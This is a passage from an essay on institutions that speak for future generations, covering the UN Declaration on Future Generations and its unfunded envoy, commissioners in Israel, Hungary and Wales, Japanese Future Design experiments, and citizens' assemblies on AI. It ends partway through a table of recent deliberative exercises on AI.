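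In Scotland the group took a more democratic route. One of its vice-chairs, the Scottish National Party MP Philippa Whitford, worked with the secretariat on a resolution for a future generations law, which her party's conference passed in 2020. The party put a version of it in its manifesto for the 2021 election, so voters had a chance to accept or reject the policy. The party won, and a minister then had the task of appointing a commissioner. By December 2025 Scotland still had no commissioner, and Hilton thought one was somewhat unlikely to be appointed.

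The group's main research project, an inquiry into long-term policymaking, took evidence from former ministers, former heads of the civil service and the Nobel laureate Angus Deaton, but the secretariat never published the report. In early 2024 Baylon had to leave because of a family emergency and there was no money for a replacement, so the group lost its registration that March. Hilton says it registered again and resumed events in November 2025, with new officers.

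AI was never central to the group's work. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a recommendation to donors, mentions the group's hope of researching large language models, the security of AI systems and autonomous weapons. The group then closed for about 20 months, just as AI was becoming an important subject in British politics.

### Lord Bird's bill

The group's co-chair, John Bird, founded *The Big Issue*, a magazine that homeless people sell on the street, and sits in the House of Lords without a party. He introduced his Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill in October 2019. In a later speech to the Lords, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022), he said the bill had begun "very much as an imitation" of a Welsh law. The group voted to support the bill, and its staff spent about a quarter of their time on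 the campaign.

The version of January 2020 would have:

- required the government to set wellbeing goals and report on progress towards them;
- required an assessment of the effect on future generations of any proposed change in spending, tax or policy;
- created a commissioner to act as guardian of future generations' interests, and a joint committee of both houses;
- made some companies report how their activities affected the wellbeing goals.

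The government replied in March 2020 that it could not support the bill "as it stands". Bird's team and the secretariat rewrote it to appeal to the Conservative majority. The new version replaced the single commissioner with a commission drawn from all four nations of the United Kingdom. It also gave one minister in each department a duty to promote the interests of future generations, and required the Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's finances, to consider those interests.

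Only three peers spoke against the new bill at its second reading in June 2021. The Lords passed it in February 2022, as Big Issue's *Future generations bill passes final stage in House of Lords* reports. The Conservative MP Simon Fell sponsored it in the Commons, where it lapsed at the end of the session. Bird reintroduced it in July 2022, but Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2022-23* lists that version as no longer before Parliament.

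Brian and Hilton had warned that private members' bills are mostly campaigning devices and rarely become law, so the failure does not prove that MPs opposed the idea. The group's chair claimed the support of seventy MPs in a PoliticsHome article, *We must look to the long-term*. But the government did oppose the idea, and the Attorney General's office told the group that existing safeguards were sufficient.

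Only the unelected House of Lords passed the bill. It could not become law without the Commons, so elected MPs decided how far it went. Had they passed it, opponents could later have repealed it by an ordinary vote, because British law gives statutes of this kind no special protection. Jones and colleagues had pointed out this difficulty in their paper. They hoped that a future Bill of Rights might include the rights of future generations, because politicians find such laws hard to repeal. But that would also make it hard for a later majority to repeal the law if it disagreed about what those rights required.

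### From "Our Common Agenda" to the Declaration

The UN campaign is older than longtermism. UNU, the UN's university, traces the idea of an international representative for future people to the Brundtland Commission's 1987 report on sustainable development. Advocacy groups such as the World Future Council had promoted the idea for years before Secretary-General António Guterres included it in "Our Common Agenda", his September 2021 plan for reforming the UN. He also discussed existential risk there and proposed regular reports on global dangers.

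Three years later, at the Summit of the Future in New York, world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, with the Declaration on Future Generations as an annex. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury 2026) calls it the first intergovernmental agreement to formally recognise the interests of people not yet born. In the Declaration, which is not legally binding, states promised to take those interests into account in their decisions and to meet in 2028 to review progress.

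| Proposal in "Our Common Agenda" | What happened |
|---|---|
| A Declaration on Future Generations | States adopted it in September 2024 |
| A special envoy for future generations | States "took note" of the idea but did not fund the post |
| A new role for the Trusteeship Council, a dormant UN body, in representing later generations | The Declaration did not include it |
| A UN Futures Lab to encourage long-term thinking | A network of this kind now works across UN agencies |

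The paragraph on the envoy, quoted in full on the UN's official tracker, *Paragraph 32(a)*, uses the phrase "take note", which in UN usage means neither approval nor rejection. The wording was deliberate. The Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) reports that diplomats had argued over every sentence for months.

### The part played by longtermists, and the place of AI

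The policy brief *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (2023) recommended that the Declaration cover only four issues, one of which was the management of existential risks. The others were sustainability, the responsible development of new technology and long-term development. The brief also called for an envoy or high commissioner to give future generations a voice, and for a UN forum where states could discuss them. Instead of a forum, states agreed to only one review meeting, in 2028.

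The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which people from effective altruism founded in Geneva in 2021, took part in consultations before the summit. It is the clearest case of a longtermist organisation working on the Declaration, since it declares an interest in the long-term future, but there is little public evidence of how much it changed the result. Tilbury's history of the process names UN officials and the governments of Jamaica and the Netherlands, which led the negotiations, but mentions no longtermist group. Hilton's group had spoken to UN officials in June 2021, three months before "Our Common Agenda" appeared, but Brian and Hilton called their influence on it "negligible" and believed Guterres would have made the same proposals without them.

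The long history of the idea supports them and makes it implausible that effective altruists invented the cause to promote their views on AI.

The Declaration covers AI only briefly and deals with the risks of new technology in general terms. States made their specific commitments on AI in the summit's other annex, the Global Digital Compact, where they agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular international dialogue about how to govern it. AI has become a major subject at the UN, but the UN has no official spokesman for future generations.

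### An envoy without a budget

In October 2024 a senior UN official said that Guterres intended to appoint the envoy "in the coming weeks". His staff drew up a job description and a budget, but in June 2025 the states' budget committee declined to fund the post. The UN also left it out of its proposed 2026 budget. The official tracker now lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's reforms and shortage of money.

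Some less visible work has continued. The UN is setting up a network of officials responsible for future generations in each of its agencies. The UN's *Paragraph 31* lists the network as due by the end of June 2026 and still in progress. Jamaica and the Netherlands have organised a group of sympathetic governments. Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, thinks this routine work may prove as important as the envoy.

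She contrasts the UN's delays with the European Commission's progress. In March 2026 the Commission adopted a strategy on fairness between generations, with a named commissioner and a promise to report in early 2028. Much of the strategy concerns jobs, housing, education and health care for people alive today, and its "Youth Check" examines how new policies affect the young.

Governments authorised the Declaration, though many of them never face a free election. A citizen who dislikes it can complain only to her own government, which is free to ignore the Declaration. An envoy could probably have advised and persuaded but not bound anyone, so the lack of a mandate from future people is a weak objection to the post. The objection would be stronger if the envoy claimed to know what future people wanted on questions that divide people alive today, such as how fast to develop AI.

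The envoy's accountability would depend largely on who paid for the post. *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, from the School of International Futures (SOIF), proposes using philanthropic money. SOIF had earlier worked with the Westminster group on a scheme in which citizens checked bills for their long-term effects. Private money might save the post, which would cost far less than most of what donors fund in AI safety. But member states had already refused to pay, so a donor who did would be bypassing one of the few clear decisions they had made about the envoy. An envoy who depended on a few foundations would also have the same problem as the Horizon fellows. States could reduce that problem by approving the donations openly and publishing their terms.

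Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so the decision will probably fall to his successor.

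## Commissioners for future generations in Israel, Hungary and Wales

The United Nations has not appointed its envoy, but Israel, Hungary and Wales have each given an official the job of looking after future generations. González-Ricoy's *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term* calls these offices watchdogs because they mostly advise and monitor governments. The Israeli and Hungarian commissioners could also delay official action. Israel later abolished its office and Hungary demoted its commissioner, while Wales still has its commissioner, who cannot block anything. The three cases only partly support the claim that politicians abolish strong offices and ignore weak ones.

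### Israel's commissioner

In March 2001 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commissioner for Future Generations by amending the law on its own proceedings. Yosef Lapid, an opposition member, had proposed the change with five colleagues. According to the law's explanatory notes, translated into English in a brochure by the Knesset Commission for Future Generations, politicians solve their voters' current problems and leave the long run to another government. The notes propose "an ombudsman to represent the as yet unborn generations", who might look at pollution, pension funds or genetic engineering. They give the Millennium Bug, a fault in software that could not handle dates after 1999, as an example of a problem that earlier attention could have prevented. The law lists 12 fields, including technology, so a commissioner in office today would be able to examine a bill on AI.

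The chairs of three Knesset committees drew up the shortlist with three academics chosen by the House Committee, which handles the Knesset's internal affairs. They had to recommend at least two candidates, each with four votes. The Speaker then appointed one of them for a renewable five-year term, with the House Committee's approval. Candidates needed a degree, five years' experience in one of the 12 fields, and two years out of party politics. The Speaker and the House Committee could dismiss a commissioner for misconduct, incapacity or a serious conviction, but not for giving unwelcome advice. The Knesset's budget included a separate item for the commissioner, and the House Committee set the terms for his staff.

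The commissioner had four main powers:

- The Knesset had to send him every bill, and its committees had to send him almost all the draft regulations they considered.
- If he declared that a bill was particularly relevant to future generations, the committee had to invite him to its debate and allow him reasonable time to collect data and write an opinion.
- A summary of his opinion went to the full Knesset with the bill.
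- He could demand documents from ministries, local authorities and other bodies that the State Comptroller audits. A minister could refuse on grounds of security, foreign relations or public safety.

The second power allowed him to delay bills. The law set no limit on "reasonable time", and the translation appears to let the commissioner decide how long that was. A government that needs a bill before a budget deadline cannot easily wait, so even a short delay gave him bargaining power. According to NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations (2001-2006) (NCFG)*, the World Future Council regards this power as an informal veto.

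Shlomo Shoham, a former judge and the only person to hold the post, described its power to delay more modestly. He had been legal adviser to the Knesset committee that considered Lapid's bill. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes him as saying that "uncomfortable delays" risked antagonising everyone, so he rarely used the power, and then only behind the scenes. His restraint probably avoided conflict for a while, but voters could not judge a delay he had negotiated in private, which made him harder to hold to account.

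### What Shoham achieved

Shoham later told the Knesset that in five years his office had dealt with 273 matters, including 93 bills. It had written 145 opinions and position papers, and made 73 recommendations on legislation. These figures don't measure how often anyone changed a decision because of him.

One of the first bills Shoham promoted was meant to regulate building and conservation along the Mediterranean coast. In 2004 the Knesset passed a coastal protection law, which set up a committee to approve plans for building near the shore. Environmental groups had also campaigned for the law, so Shoham was not the only one who could claim some credit for it.

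The other case concerned pensions. Israel's pension funds had large deficits, which the commission blamed on bad forecasts, and Shoham joined the steering committee for a law making pensions compulsory. He said his office had been the first to raise the idea of a later retirement age in the Knesset. A 2004 law raised the age from 65 to 67 for men and from 60 to 62 for women. But the Finance Ministry also wanted to reduce the deficits, and might have got the law passed without him.

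Neither case needed a representative for people not yet born, because many of the people who would use the beaches or retire on the pensions were already alive, and some of them could vote.

### Why the Knesset abolished the office

Shoham's term ended in 2006 and the Knesset never replaced him. By that October, Avigdor Yitzhaki, who chaired the governing coalition, had introduced a bill to abolish the post, according to the Knesset's House Committee minutes (2006). The bill did not pass. Two other members, Yariv Levin of Likud and Moshe Gafni of the ultra-Orthodox party United Torah Judaism, tried again to abolish the post in 2010.

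The best record of legislators' objections to the office is the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2010), the uncorrected minutes of the House Committee's debate that November. Gafni complained that legal advisers, the State Comptroller and the High Court already monitored members. He believed members should think about future generations themselves, without another official above them. The commissioner's Hebrew title, *netziv*, was also that of the British High Commissioner who once governed Palestine, and Gafni joked that the Knesset could ask Britain to send another.

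Levin's objection was more philosophical. He was happy for the Knesset's research centre to forecast how many Bedouin would live in a part of the Negev desert by 2020. But one member might welcome the growth of their villages, another might see a danger to the state, and a third might want a compromise. The forecast could not settle who was right, and voters elected members to argue about it. He said the commissioner had been appointed with a personal agenda. Levin could debate another member as an equal, but did not know how to argue with a commissioner he likened to "the oracle of Delphi".

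Dov Khenin, of the left-wing party Hadash, answered that modern politics has a built-in bias towards the short term, and that the commissioner helped members correct it. They could vote against his advice, and had done so. Nitzan Horowitz, of the left-wing party Meretz, pointed out that the office could not compel, decide or punish. Naor Yerushalmi, who ran an umbrella group of environmental organisations, said that every interest except that of future generations had lobbyists. Shoham added that nobody had ever used one of his opinions to challenge the Knesset in the High Court.

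Levin accepted that he could ignore the advice, but complained that he would then have to defend himself in public against someone with the standing of an impartial authority. He had a point, because the founding law asked the commissioner both to speak for one group and to be guided "purely by professional considerations". A lawyer can do both in court, where everyone knows who the client is and another lawyer speaks for the other side. Shoham had no opponent of equal rank, and he told the committee that the public had seen his office as objective.

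Khenin and Horowitz could also have replied that the Knesset had created the power of delay and was free to remove it. It could do so by ordinary law, so the commissioner never held his power against the will of a settled majority. The Knesset had also gone four years without a commissioner by leaving the post empty, with no need for a repeal. This answers the charge that an unelected official had taken over the legislature, but it doesn't make every delay acceptable. A majority may be unable to change the law in time to save one urgent bill, and some of the members who had to live with the post were not among those who created it in 2001. The Knesset could have dealt with much of this by limiting each delay to, say, 30 days and letting a committee waive it.

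By 2010, the power to delay was no longer the main issue, and Shoham told the committee that he would not mind losing it. The national students' union and the environmental groups proposed a weaker office, and Horowitz suggested letting each new Knesset replace the commissioner. Levin said the compromise was much worse than the existing law. The committee voted four to one for the abolition bill, and the Knesset abolished the office that year.

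Some members had more practical reasons. Rachel Adatto, of the opposition party Kadima, said the environment ministry, campaign groups and members themselves now paid far more attention to the long term than in 2001. Avraham Michaeli of Shas, another ultra-Orthodox party, saw no sense in paying for both a commissioner and a research centre. A Knesset researcher quoted by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development also blamed the cost of the office, and members' feeling that it had too much authority to interfere. Shoham's explanation was that there was a new prime minister and a new Speaker, and that he had offended people with particular interests. Levin replied that he objected to exactly this attitude, which assumed that Shoham saw the common good and everyone else saw only their own interests.

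Five members from four parties proposed a new commission in the Knesset's *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים* (2021), but it did not become law.

### Hungary's commissioner becomes a deputy

Shoham said that Hungary had set up its own office because of Israel's experience. Hungarian campaigners had also spent years lobbying for one, according to an interview in *Solutions*. In December 2007 parliament amended its ombudsman law to create a Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations. The National Council for Sustainable Development's *Institutions* summarises the change. In 2008 parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, to a six-year term. His office was independent and had about 35 staff.

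Fülöp's main task was to protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment. He could investigate complaints, suspend administrative orders and ask the Constitutional Court to act, so he was more like an ordinary ombudsman than Shoham had been. Living people brought him complaints, usually about a particular site such as a factory or a forest, so they could correct him if he misunderstood the problem.

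One of Fülöp's best-known cases concerned a large straw-burning power station planned next to the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage Site. He objected that the authorities had not properly considered its effect on the region. The power station was never built, though winemakers had also fought it.

In 2010 Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to adopt a new constitution without the opposition. From January 2012 a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights replaced the separate ombudsmen, and Fülöp became one of the commissioner's deputies. He resigned in August 2012, effective 1 September, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *HUNGARY* (2012). The Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights' *The Role of the Ombudsman* attributes his departure to the reorganisation. Kiss (2012), in *The End of a New Hope*, called the office a great success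 that the new constitution had significantly downgraded. Kiss was writing for the Access Initiative, a campaign group that Fülöp had helped to found, so his verdict is a friendly one.

Under the new system the deputy can propose an inquiry or a case for the Constitutional Court, but the commissioner decides whether to go ahead. Parliament elects both, as Hungary's *Fundamental Law* provides. Election requires a two-thirds majority, which should force parties to agree on a candidate, but for most of the decade after 2010 Fidesz had enough seats to choose on its own.

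The deputy still has some influence. Bándi (2020), who held the post, notes in *Interests of Future Generations, Environmental Protection and the Fundamental Law* that the ombudsman law gives the deputy several special powers. In 2018 the Constitutional Court struck down a bill that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The judges reasoned that the state may not weaken existing protection of water that later generations will need. Bándi had opposed the change and helped to make the argument against it, though he had less power than Fülöp and could not bring the case himself. The country's president, János Áder, took the bill to court.

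### The Welsh Act

Wales put most of the responsibility on public bodies. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires them to work towards seven goals, including a prosperous, a more equal and a globally responsible Wales. They must also follow five ways of working: thinking long-term, preventing problems, joining up their policies, collaborating and involving the public. A comparison by the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights lists 44 such bodies, including the Welsh Government and local councils, and the number has since grown to 56. The goals are much broader than trusteeship in Thompson's sense, because they describe a good society as well as how to govern one.

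A commissioner with about 20 staff and a budget of roughly £1.5 million a year advises the public bodies and can review how they work. Bodies must follow a review's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to or choose another way of meeting the goals, and they must publish their response. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years and set the budget, although the commissioner oversees their own government. Labour ministers appointed the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, who had advised an earlier Labour government in Wales. Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023.

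Howe's most famous intervention was against the M4 relief road, a planned 14-mile motorway around Newport that would have cost at least £1.4 billion and crossed the Gwent Levels, a wetland with protected wildlife. In 2017 she told the public inquiry that the plan did not meet the requirements of the Act. The government's lawyers disagreed, and the inspector recommended building the road. In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road. He said he could not justify the cost, and that even if the money had been available, he would have given the environmental damage more weight than the inspector did.

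Drakeford could have rejected the road without Howe, who had no power to stop it. His predecessor, Carwyn Jones, had favoured the plan while the same Act was in force, so the change of leader probably mattered more than the law. But Howe had given the road's opponents an official argument based on a statute that the government itself had introduced. Opponents of the decision could also contest it, as the Welsh Conservatives did by promising to build the road in their 2021 manifesto, though they lost the election.

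### Whether anyone can enforce the Act

Residents can do little with the Act to challenge a public body in court. When Neath Port Talbot council decided to close Cymer Afan Comprehensive School, opponents argued that it had breached its duties under the Act. In 2019 Mrs Justice Lambert refused to let the challenge go ahead. She called the duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and said it was owed to a class of people, not to individuals. Opponents of a school closure therefore have to rely on the council's own judgement, the commissioner's advice or the next election.

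Her ruling limits the Act's usefulness, but it answers Gafni's complaint about unelected supervisors. If judges could strike down any decision that failed to promote "a more equal Wales", they would have to choose between policies the parties disagree on. Courts could more easily enforce a narrower duty, such as publishing a project's expected costs over 50 years, without taking over the decision.

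The Auditor General for Wales must also examine every public body covered by the Act at least once in each five-year period. In 2025 he reported that the Act had influenced how many of them worked but had not led to change across the whole system. The Public Accounts Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, had already found in 2021 that progress was too slow. Part of the problem was short-term government funding, which an adviser can point out but only ministers can change. A council that learns its budget a few months in advance cannot easily plan for 25 years ahead.

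Howe rarely used her power to conduct formal reviews. She used it to review how nine public bodies bought goods and services, and later how the Welsh Government applied the Act. With so few staff, her successor cannot look closely at more than a few of the 56 bodies in any year.

The Act has no provisions specific to AI. The commissioner could ask whether a health board had considered the long-term effects of an AI system it was buying. But the Act places no duties on the companies that train the most powerful models, so the commissioner has no formal power over the danger that most worries AI-safety advocates.

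### Power and survival

| | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding law | 2001 amendment to the Knesset Law | 2007 amendment to the ombudsman law | 2015 Act |
| Who appoints | Speaker, from a shortlist | Parliament | Ministers |
| Term | 5 years | 6 years | 7 years |
| Strongest power | Time to comment on bills, with no fixed limit | Suspending administrative orders and going to the Constitutional Court | Reviews whose recommendations bodies must follow or explain why not |
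| What happened | Post empty from 2006; abolished in 2010 | Commissioner became a deputy in 2012 | Still in place, with a second commissioner |

The table seems to confirm that strong offices do not last. The two commissioners who could delay decisions lost that power within about five years, while the one who could only advise has survived twice as long. A plausible reason is that an official who can disrupt politicians' timetables makes enemies.

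But three cases are very weak evidence. Suppose an office's power had no effect on its survival, and two of the three offices were bound to lose their powers for other reasons. There would still be a one in three chance that those two were the stronger offices, because there are only three possible pairs.

The Hungarian reform merged several ombudsmen's offices, so Fülöp would probably have lost his independence even if he had antagonized no one. In Israel, Levin and Gafni rejected a purely advisory commissioner as well as one who could delay bills. They objected to any appointed official telling elected members what was good for future generations. That objection would also have applied to the Welsh commissioner, who has no power to delay bills.

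It may matter more whose work the official interferes with. Shoham worked inside the Knesset and commented on the bills of the legislators who decided whether his post would continue. The Welsh commissioner mostly reviews councils, health boards and ministers, so most of the criticism falls on them and not on the Senedd, which could repeal the Act. This explanation rests on the same few cases, but researchers could test it on the many parliamentary committees and councils in other countries that deal with the long term.

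The second half of the claim, that weak offices get ignored, is closer to the truth. *Considering Future Generations in Democratic Governance* (Tasaki and Kameyama, 2024) summarises a comparative study by Michael Rose, who found that such offices can usually voice the interests of future people but often lack the capacity to act as real watchdogs. Governments can ignore them, and auditors found that many Welsh bodies were ignoring parts of the Act. The M4 decision shows that governments don't always ignore these offices. An adviser seems to have the most effect when a minister already has doubts, so the office is useful but its influence is unreliable.

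None of the offices had a clear idea of whom it served. In *Insitutional reprezentation of future generations; successes and barriers*, Fodor (2013) found that four national bodies worked without a precise definition of future generations. This gave each commissioner a wide choice of causes. Shoham worked on coasts and pensions, Fülöp on pollution and Howe on transport, but another person in the same post could legally have chosen others.

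In *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, Tremmel (2021) would let offices for future generations propose laws but not delay or prevent them, which he thinks keeps the offices democratically legitimate. His proposal would answer the objection to unelected officials delaying laws, since the legislature could vote down any bill it disliked. Shoham's brochure claimed a similar authority to initiate bills, although the law it reproduces mentions only reports, advice and recommendations. A formal right to propose bills would at least force members to vote publicly on a commissioner's ideas. It would be much less useful against a harmful bill that the majority wanted to pass quickly, the situation the power of delay suited best.

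## Citizens who stand in for future people: Japanese experiments and citizens' assemblies

The commissioners in Israel, Hungary and Wales largely decided for themselves which interests of future people to defend. Researchers in Japan have tried giving that job to ordinary citizens, asking some to speak as if they belonged to a later generation. The philosopher Tyler John would instead give it to assemblies of young people, and let a later assembly reward an earlier one for good advice. Universities have also begun to hold assemblies and polls on AI, which offer some evidence of how non-specialists handle the subject once they have studied it.

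### Future Design

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo calls his approach Future Design. He lives in Kochi, a Japanese city that expects a huge earthquake within a few decades. In *Designing the world with future generations in mind* (2022), he complains that nobody there is preparing the city's infrastructure for it. He wants institutions to encourage "futurability", the ability to take satisfaction in decisions that put later generations' well-being ahead of short-term gains.

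Saijo's main method is to choose some living people to act as an "imaginary future generation" and have them negotiate with everyone else. In *Future Design* (2019), he recalls that he first called this group the "Ministry of the Future". He then learned that the Iroquois had long made decisions from the perspective of the seventh generation to come.

The participants are role-playing, and nobody has to pretend that future people chose them to speak. Saijo thinks living people will decide differently if someone in the room has the job of looking back at them from the future.

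### Negotiating with an imagined generation

Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested this claim on students at Kochi University of Technology. They arranged 180 students into 12 chains of five groups, with three students in each group. The groups in a chain played one after another:

1. The first group had ten minutes to choose between 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen, and to agree how to share the money.
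2. If it took the larger sum, both of the next group's options fell by 900 yen. If it took the smaller sum, the next group had the same options as the first.
3. The next group came in after the first had left, saw the earlier choice on a whiteboard, and made its own.

Five groups that always took the larger sum would get 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen, a total of 9,000. Five that always took the smaller sum would get 13,500 yen in total. But each group earned more by taking the larger sum, and later groups could not reward or punish it for its choice.

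In seven of the chains, one member of every group had to negotiate on behalf of later groups, though that student's own pay still depended on what the present group took. Groups with such a member chose the smaller, sustainable sum 21 times out of 35 (60%), while groups without one chose it 7 times out of 25 (28%).

When one member of a group spoke for later groups, the other two also behaved differently. By the end of the discussion, 54% of these other members favoured the sustainable option, compared with 28% of students in groups where nobody had that role. But of the 33 students in the role whose final opinion was clear, ten preferred to take more money at the expense of the people they were supposed to represent.

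The effect came mostly from groups that would otherwise have been selfish. A questionnaire identified students who tend to share rewards fairly. Among groups with at least one member who did not, 13 of the 21 with a future representative chose the sustainable option, compared with none of the nine without one. When all three members tended to share fairly, having a representative made little difference.

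The evidence is somewhat weaker than it would be from 60 independent groups, because groups could see what earlier ones in their chain had done. Comparing whole chains is safer. The five ordinary chains made 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 sustainable choices, and the other seven made 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. Of the 792 ways to divide these 12 scores into sets of five and seven, 39 (about 5%) produce a gap between their averages at least this large in either direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation but still a real possibility.

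Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students may have felt obliged to do what their professors seemed to want. The earlier groups could see the later ones sitting in the waiting room, and one person in three spoke for future people, a much larger share than there would be in a town meeting.

The game also left out the hardest part of representing future people, finding out what they want, because everyone knew that later groups would prefer more money. In Setälä's terms, the experiment was about negligence and could not show whether role-play leads to misrepresentation.

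### Yahaba's plan for 2060

Saijo describes Yahaba, a town of about 27,000 people in northern Japan, as the first place to use Future Design in practice. In 2015, when the town was preparing a long-term plan for 2060, residents met in four small groups. Two groups discussed the plan as themselves, and two imagined they were living there in 2060. The groups then negotiated a common set of proposals across the two perspectives.

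The groups speaking for the present concentrated on existing problems, such as childcare and care for the elderly. The groups speaking for 2060 were more interested in building on the town's strengths, including its landscape, and more willing to take on problems that would need decades of work. The 2060 groups contributed more than half of the proposals in the agreed list.

Yahaba's officials kept using the method, and in 2018 the mayor declared it a Future Design town. The town also raised water charges by about 6% after residents discussed the cost of replacing old pipes. It is hard to tell how much the role-play contributed to this, because Yahaba had been holding residents' workshops on its water supply for years. Four groups are also too few to separate the effect of the role from that of the members' personalities.

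The exercise raises few political objections. The town's elected leaders decided whether to adopt the residents' proposals, so voters who disliked the higher water charges knew to blame those leaders. The residents who spoke for 2060 also expected to pay the charges themselves, so it was harder to accuse them of being generous with other people's money.

### Later trials and failures

Role-play can also influence people who decide alone. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021), participants first imagined belonging to the next generation and said what they would ask of the present one. They then returned to their own position and chose. They were 15.8% more likely to pick the sustainable option than people who skipped the first step.

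The best recent trial on a real policy comes from Taiwan. In *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 950 people online in 2021 about four possible carbon taxes and the country's existing subsidy for renewable energy. Half of them, chosen at random, first answered five open questions about the lives of future generations and took on the role of future people. This made them 11% more likely to prefer a carbon tax, and the effect was not confined to environmentalists. But nobody had to pay a tax, and every respondent received the same small shopping voucher, so the result may overstate their support for a tax they would have to pay.

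Other results are less encouraging. Kuo and colleagues describe a study in Bangladesh in which an imaginary future generation changed decisions in rural areas but had little effect in cities. In another study, the method did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups. They also cite research showing that groups still reject the sustainable option after hearing from a future representative, partly because they fear the next generation will take the money anyway, making their sacrifice pointless.

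People also care more about some future generations than others. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two experiments with about 3,200 participants in total.<br>

In both experiments, participants chose more sustainably when the benefits would go to later members of their own group, and more selfishly when they would go to outsiders. The groups in the second experiment were Japan and China. A national assembly that imagines its own descendants may therefore neglect those of other countries, which matters for AI because its risks cross borders.

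Nobody knows how long the effects of role-play last. Both the Kochi game and the Taiwanese survey measured choices immediately after the exercise. Kuo and colleagues cite one study that found persistent changes in what people ate, but an eating habit is easier to keep than support for a tax that opponents attack every year.

### Whether younger people vote for the long term

A simpler way to help future people might be to give the young more political power, since they will live further into the future. Some philosophers have proposed reserving seats for them in parliament or giving their votes more weight. In *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, Tyler John thinks the extra weight could be fair, because everyone would have it when young. But he doubts that it would help future people much.

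Psychologists often measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Several of the studies John reviews found that older people were less patient, about as many found them more patient, and others found no relationship. Many of these studies used delays of less than a year, so they provide little evidence about attitudes to policies that take decades to pay off.

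More direct evidence comes from a survey that asked 1,213 American adults to vote on a reform of Social Security, the public pension system. The reform would raise taxes and cut benefits for a time to avoid larger tax rises and cuts later. Age made no discernible difference. People mostly rejected the reform because they doubted that it would work or that later politicians would keep the bargain.

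The strongest evidence on the other side comes from 305 Swiss referendums, in which a 20-year-old was 10% more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for environmental protection. John accepts that such a gap could change energy policy in a close vote, but he considers it too small, and too dependent on the country and the period, to justify redistributing votes.

### An assembly that a later assembly rewards

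John's own proposal relies on young people having longer left to live and doesn't assume that they are wiser. A government would select an assembly at random from citizens under 40, pay its members well and give them access to experts. The assembly could not make law, but the legislature would have to read its advice and respond. Thirty years later, a new assembly would set the original members' pension bonuses according to how well their advice had served future people.

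Suppose the first assembly meets in 2030 and has to recommend a site for nuclear waste. A cheap site will probably start to leak in 2085, and a safe one costs twice as much.

- **2030:** The assembly recommends a site. A member aged 35 will be 65 when she learns the size of her bonus.
- **2060:** The second assembly sets that bonus. Neither site would have leaked yet, so its members might be tempted to reward the cheaper choice.
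- **2090:** The third assembly sets the bonuses of the people who served in 2060. If the cheap site is leaking, it can penalise them for having rewarded a bad recommendation.
- **2120:** The fourth assembly judges the third in the same way.

The members in 2060 can foresee what will happen in 2090, so they have a reason to reward the safe site. The members in 2030 can foresee that too, so they have a reason to recommend the safe site, even though the leak is 55 years away and they will collect their bonuses in 30 years.

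This provides more accountability than any of the commissioners' offices. Everyone under 30 on the 2060 assembly would have been born after the first assembly gave its advice, so people who did not exist at the time could penalise those who had spoken for them. These younger members still would not have authorised the first assembly, and someone born in 2200 could influence that assembly only through a long series of guesses.

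The chain is also fragile because each assembly must believe the next one will exist. If every assembly had a 70% chance of surviving to the next round, the chance of completing three rounds would be 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 34%. Israel's commissioner lasted one term. Delay also reduces the value of the bonus. At 3% interest, $100,000 paid in 2060 is worth about $41,000 in 2030. If the government ignored the first assembly's advice, the second would have to guess what would have happened had the government followed it.

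The bonus would be least effective against human extinction, the danger that most worries AI-safety advocates. Suppose good advice would cut the chance of extinction before 2060 from 2% to 1%. A member expecting $100,000 if humanity survives would gain only $1,000 on average from giving that advice. If humanity did survive, the 2060 assembly might decide that the warning had been a false alarm and cut the bonus by far more than $1,000. Members would have much stronger reasons to prevent extinction, but the bonus would add little to them and might even discourage members from speaking up.

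John admits that his proposal needs experiments. Researchers could try a short version, with assemblies a year apart and bonuses paid in cash, to see whether members look beyond the next round.

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls on AI

Even a well-designed assembly is of little use if its members cannot understand the subject. Brennan complains that most voters know little about politics, and this might seem to apply especially to AI. Organisers of citizens' assemblies reply that people learn when they have time, good information and a reason to pay attention. A deliberative poll tests this more formally by surveying a random sample before and after its members receive briefings, get answers from experts and hold small-group discussions.

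Several recent exercises have dealt with AI:

| Exercise | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| US deliberative poll, October 2025 | 202 nationally, 52 in Colorado | AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 in the United States and India | AI agents that act on a user's behalf |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, November 2025 | 40 in French-speaking Switzerland | AI and society |
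| EU citizens' panel, three sessions over three months | About 150 from all 27 member states | Strengthening democracy, with AI as one of the topics |

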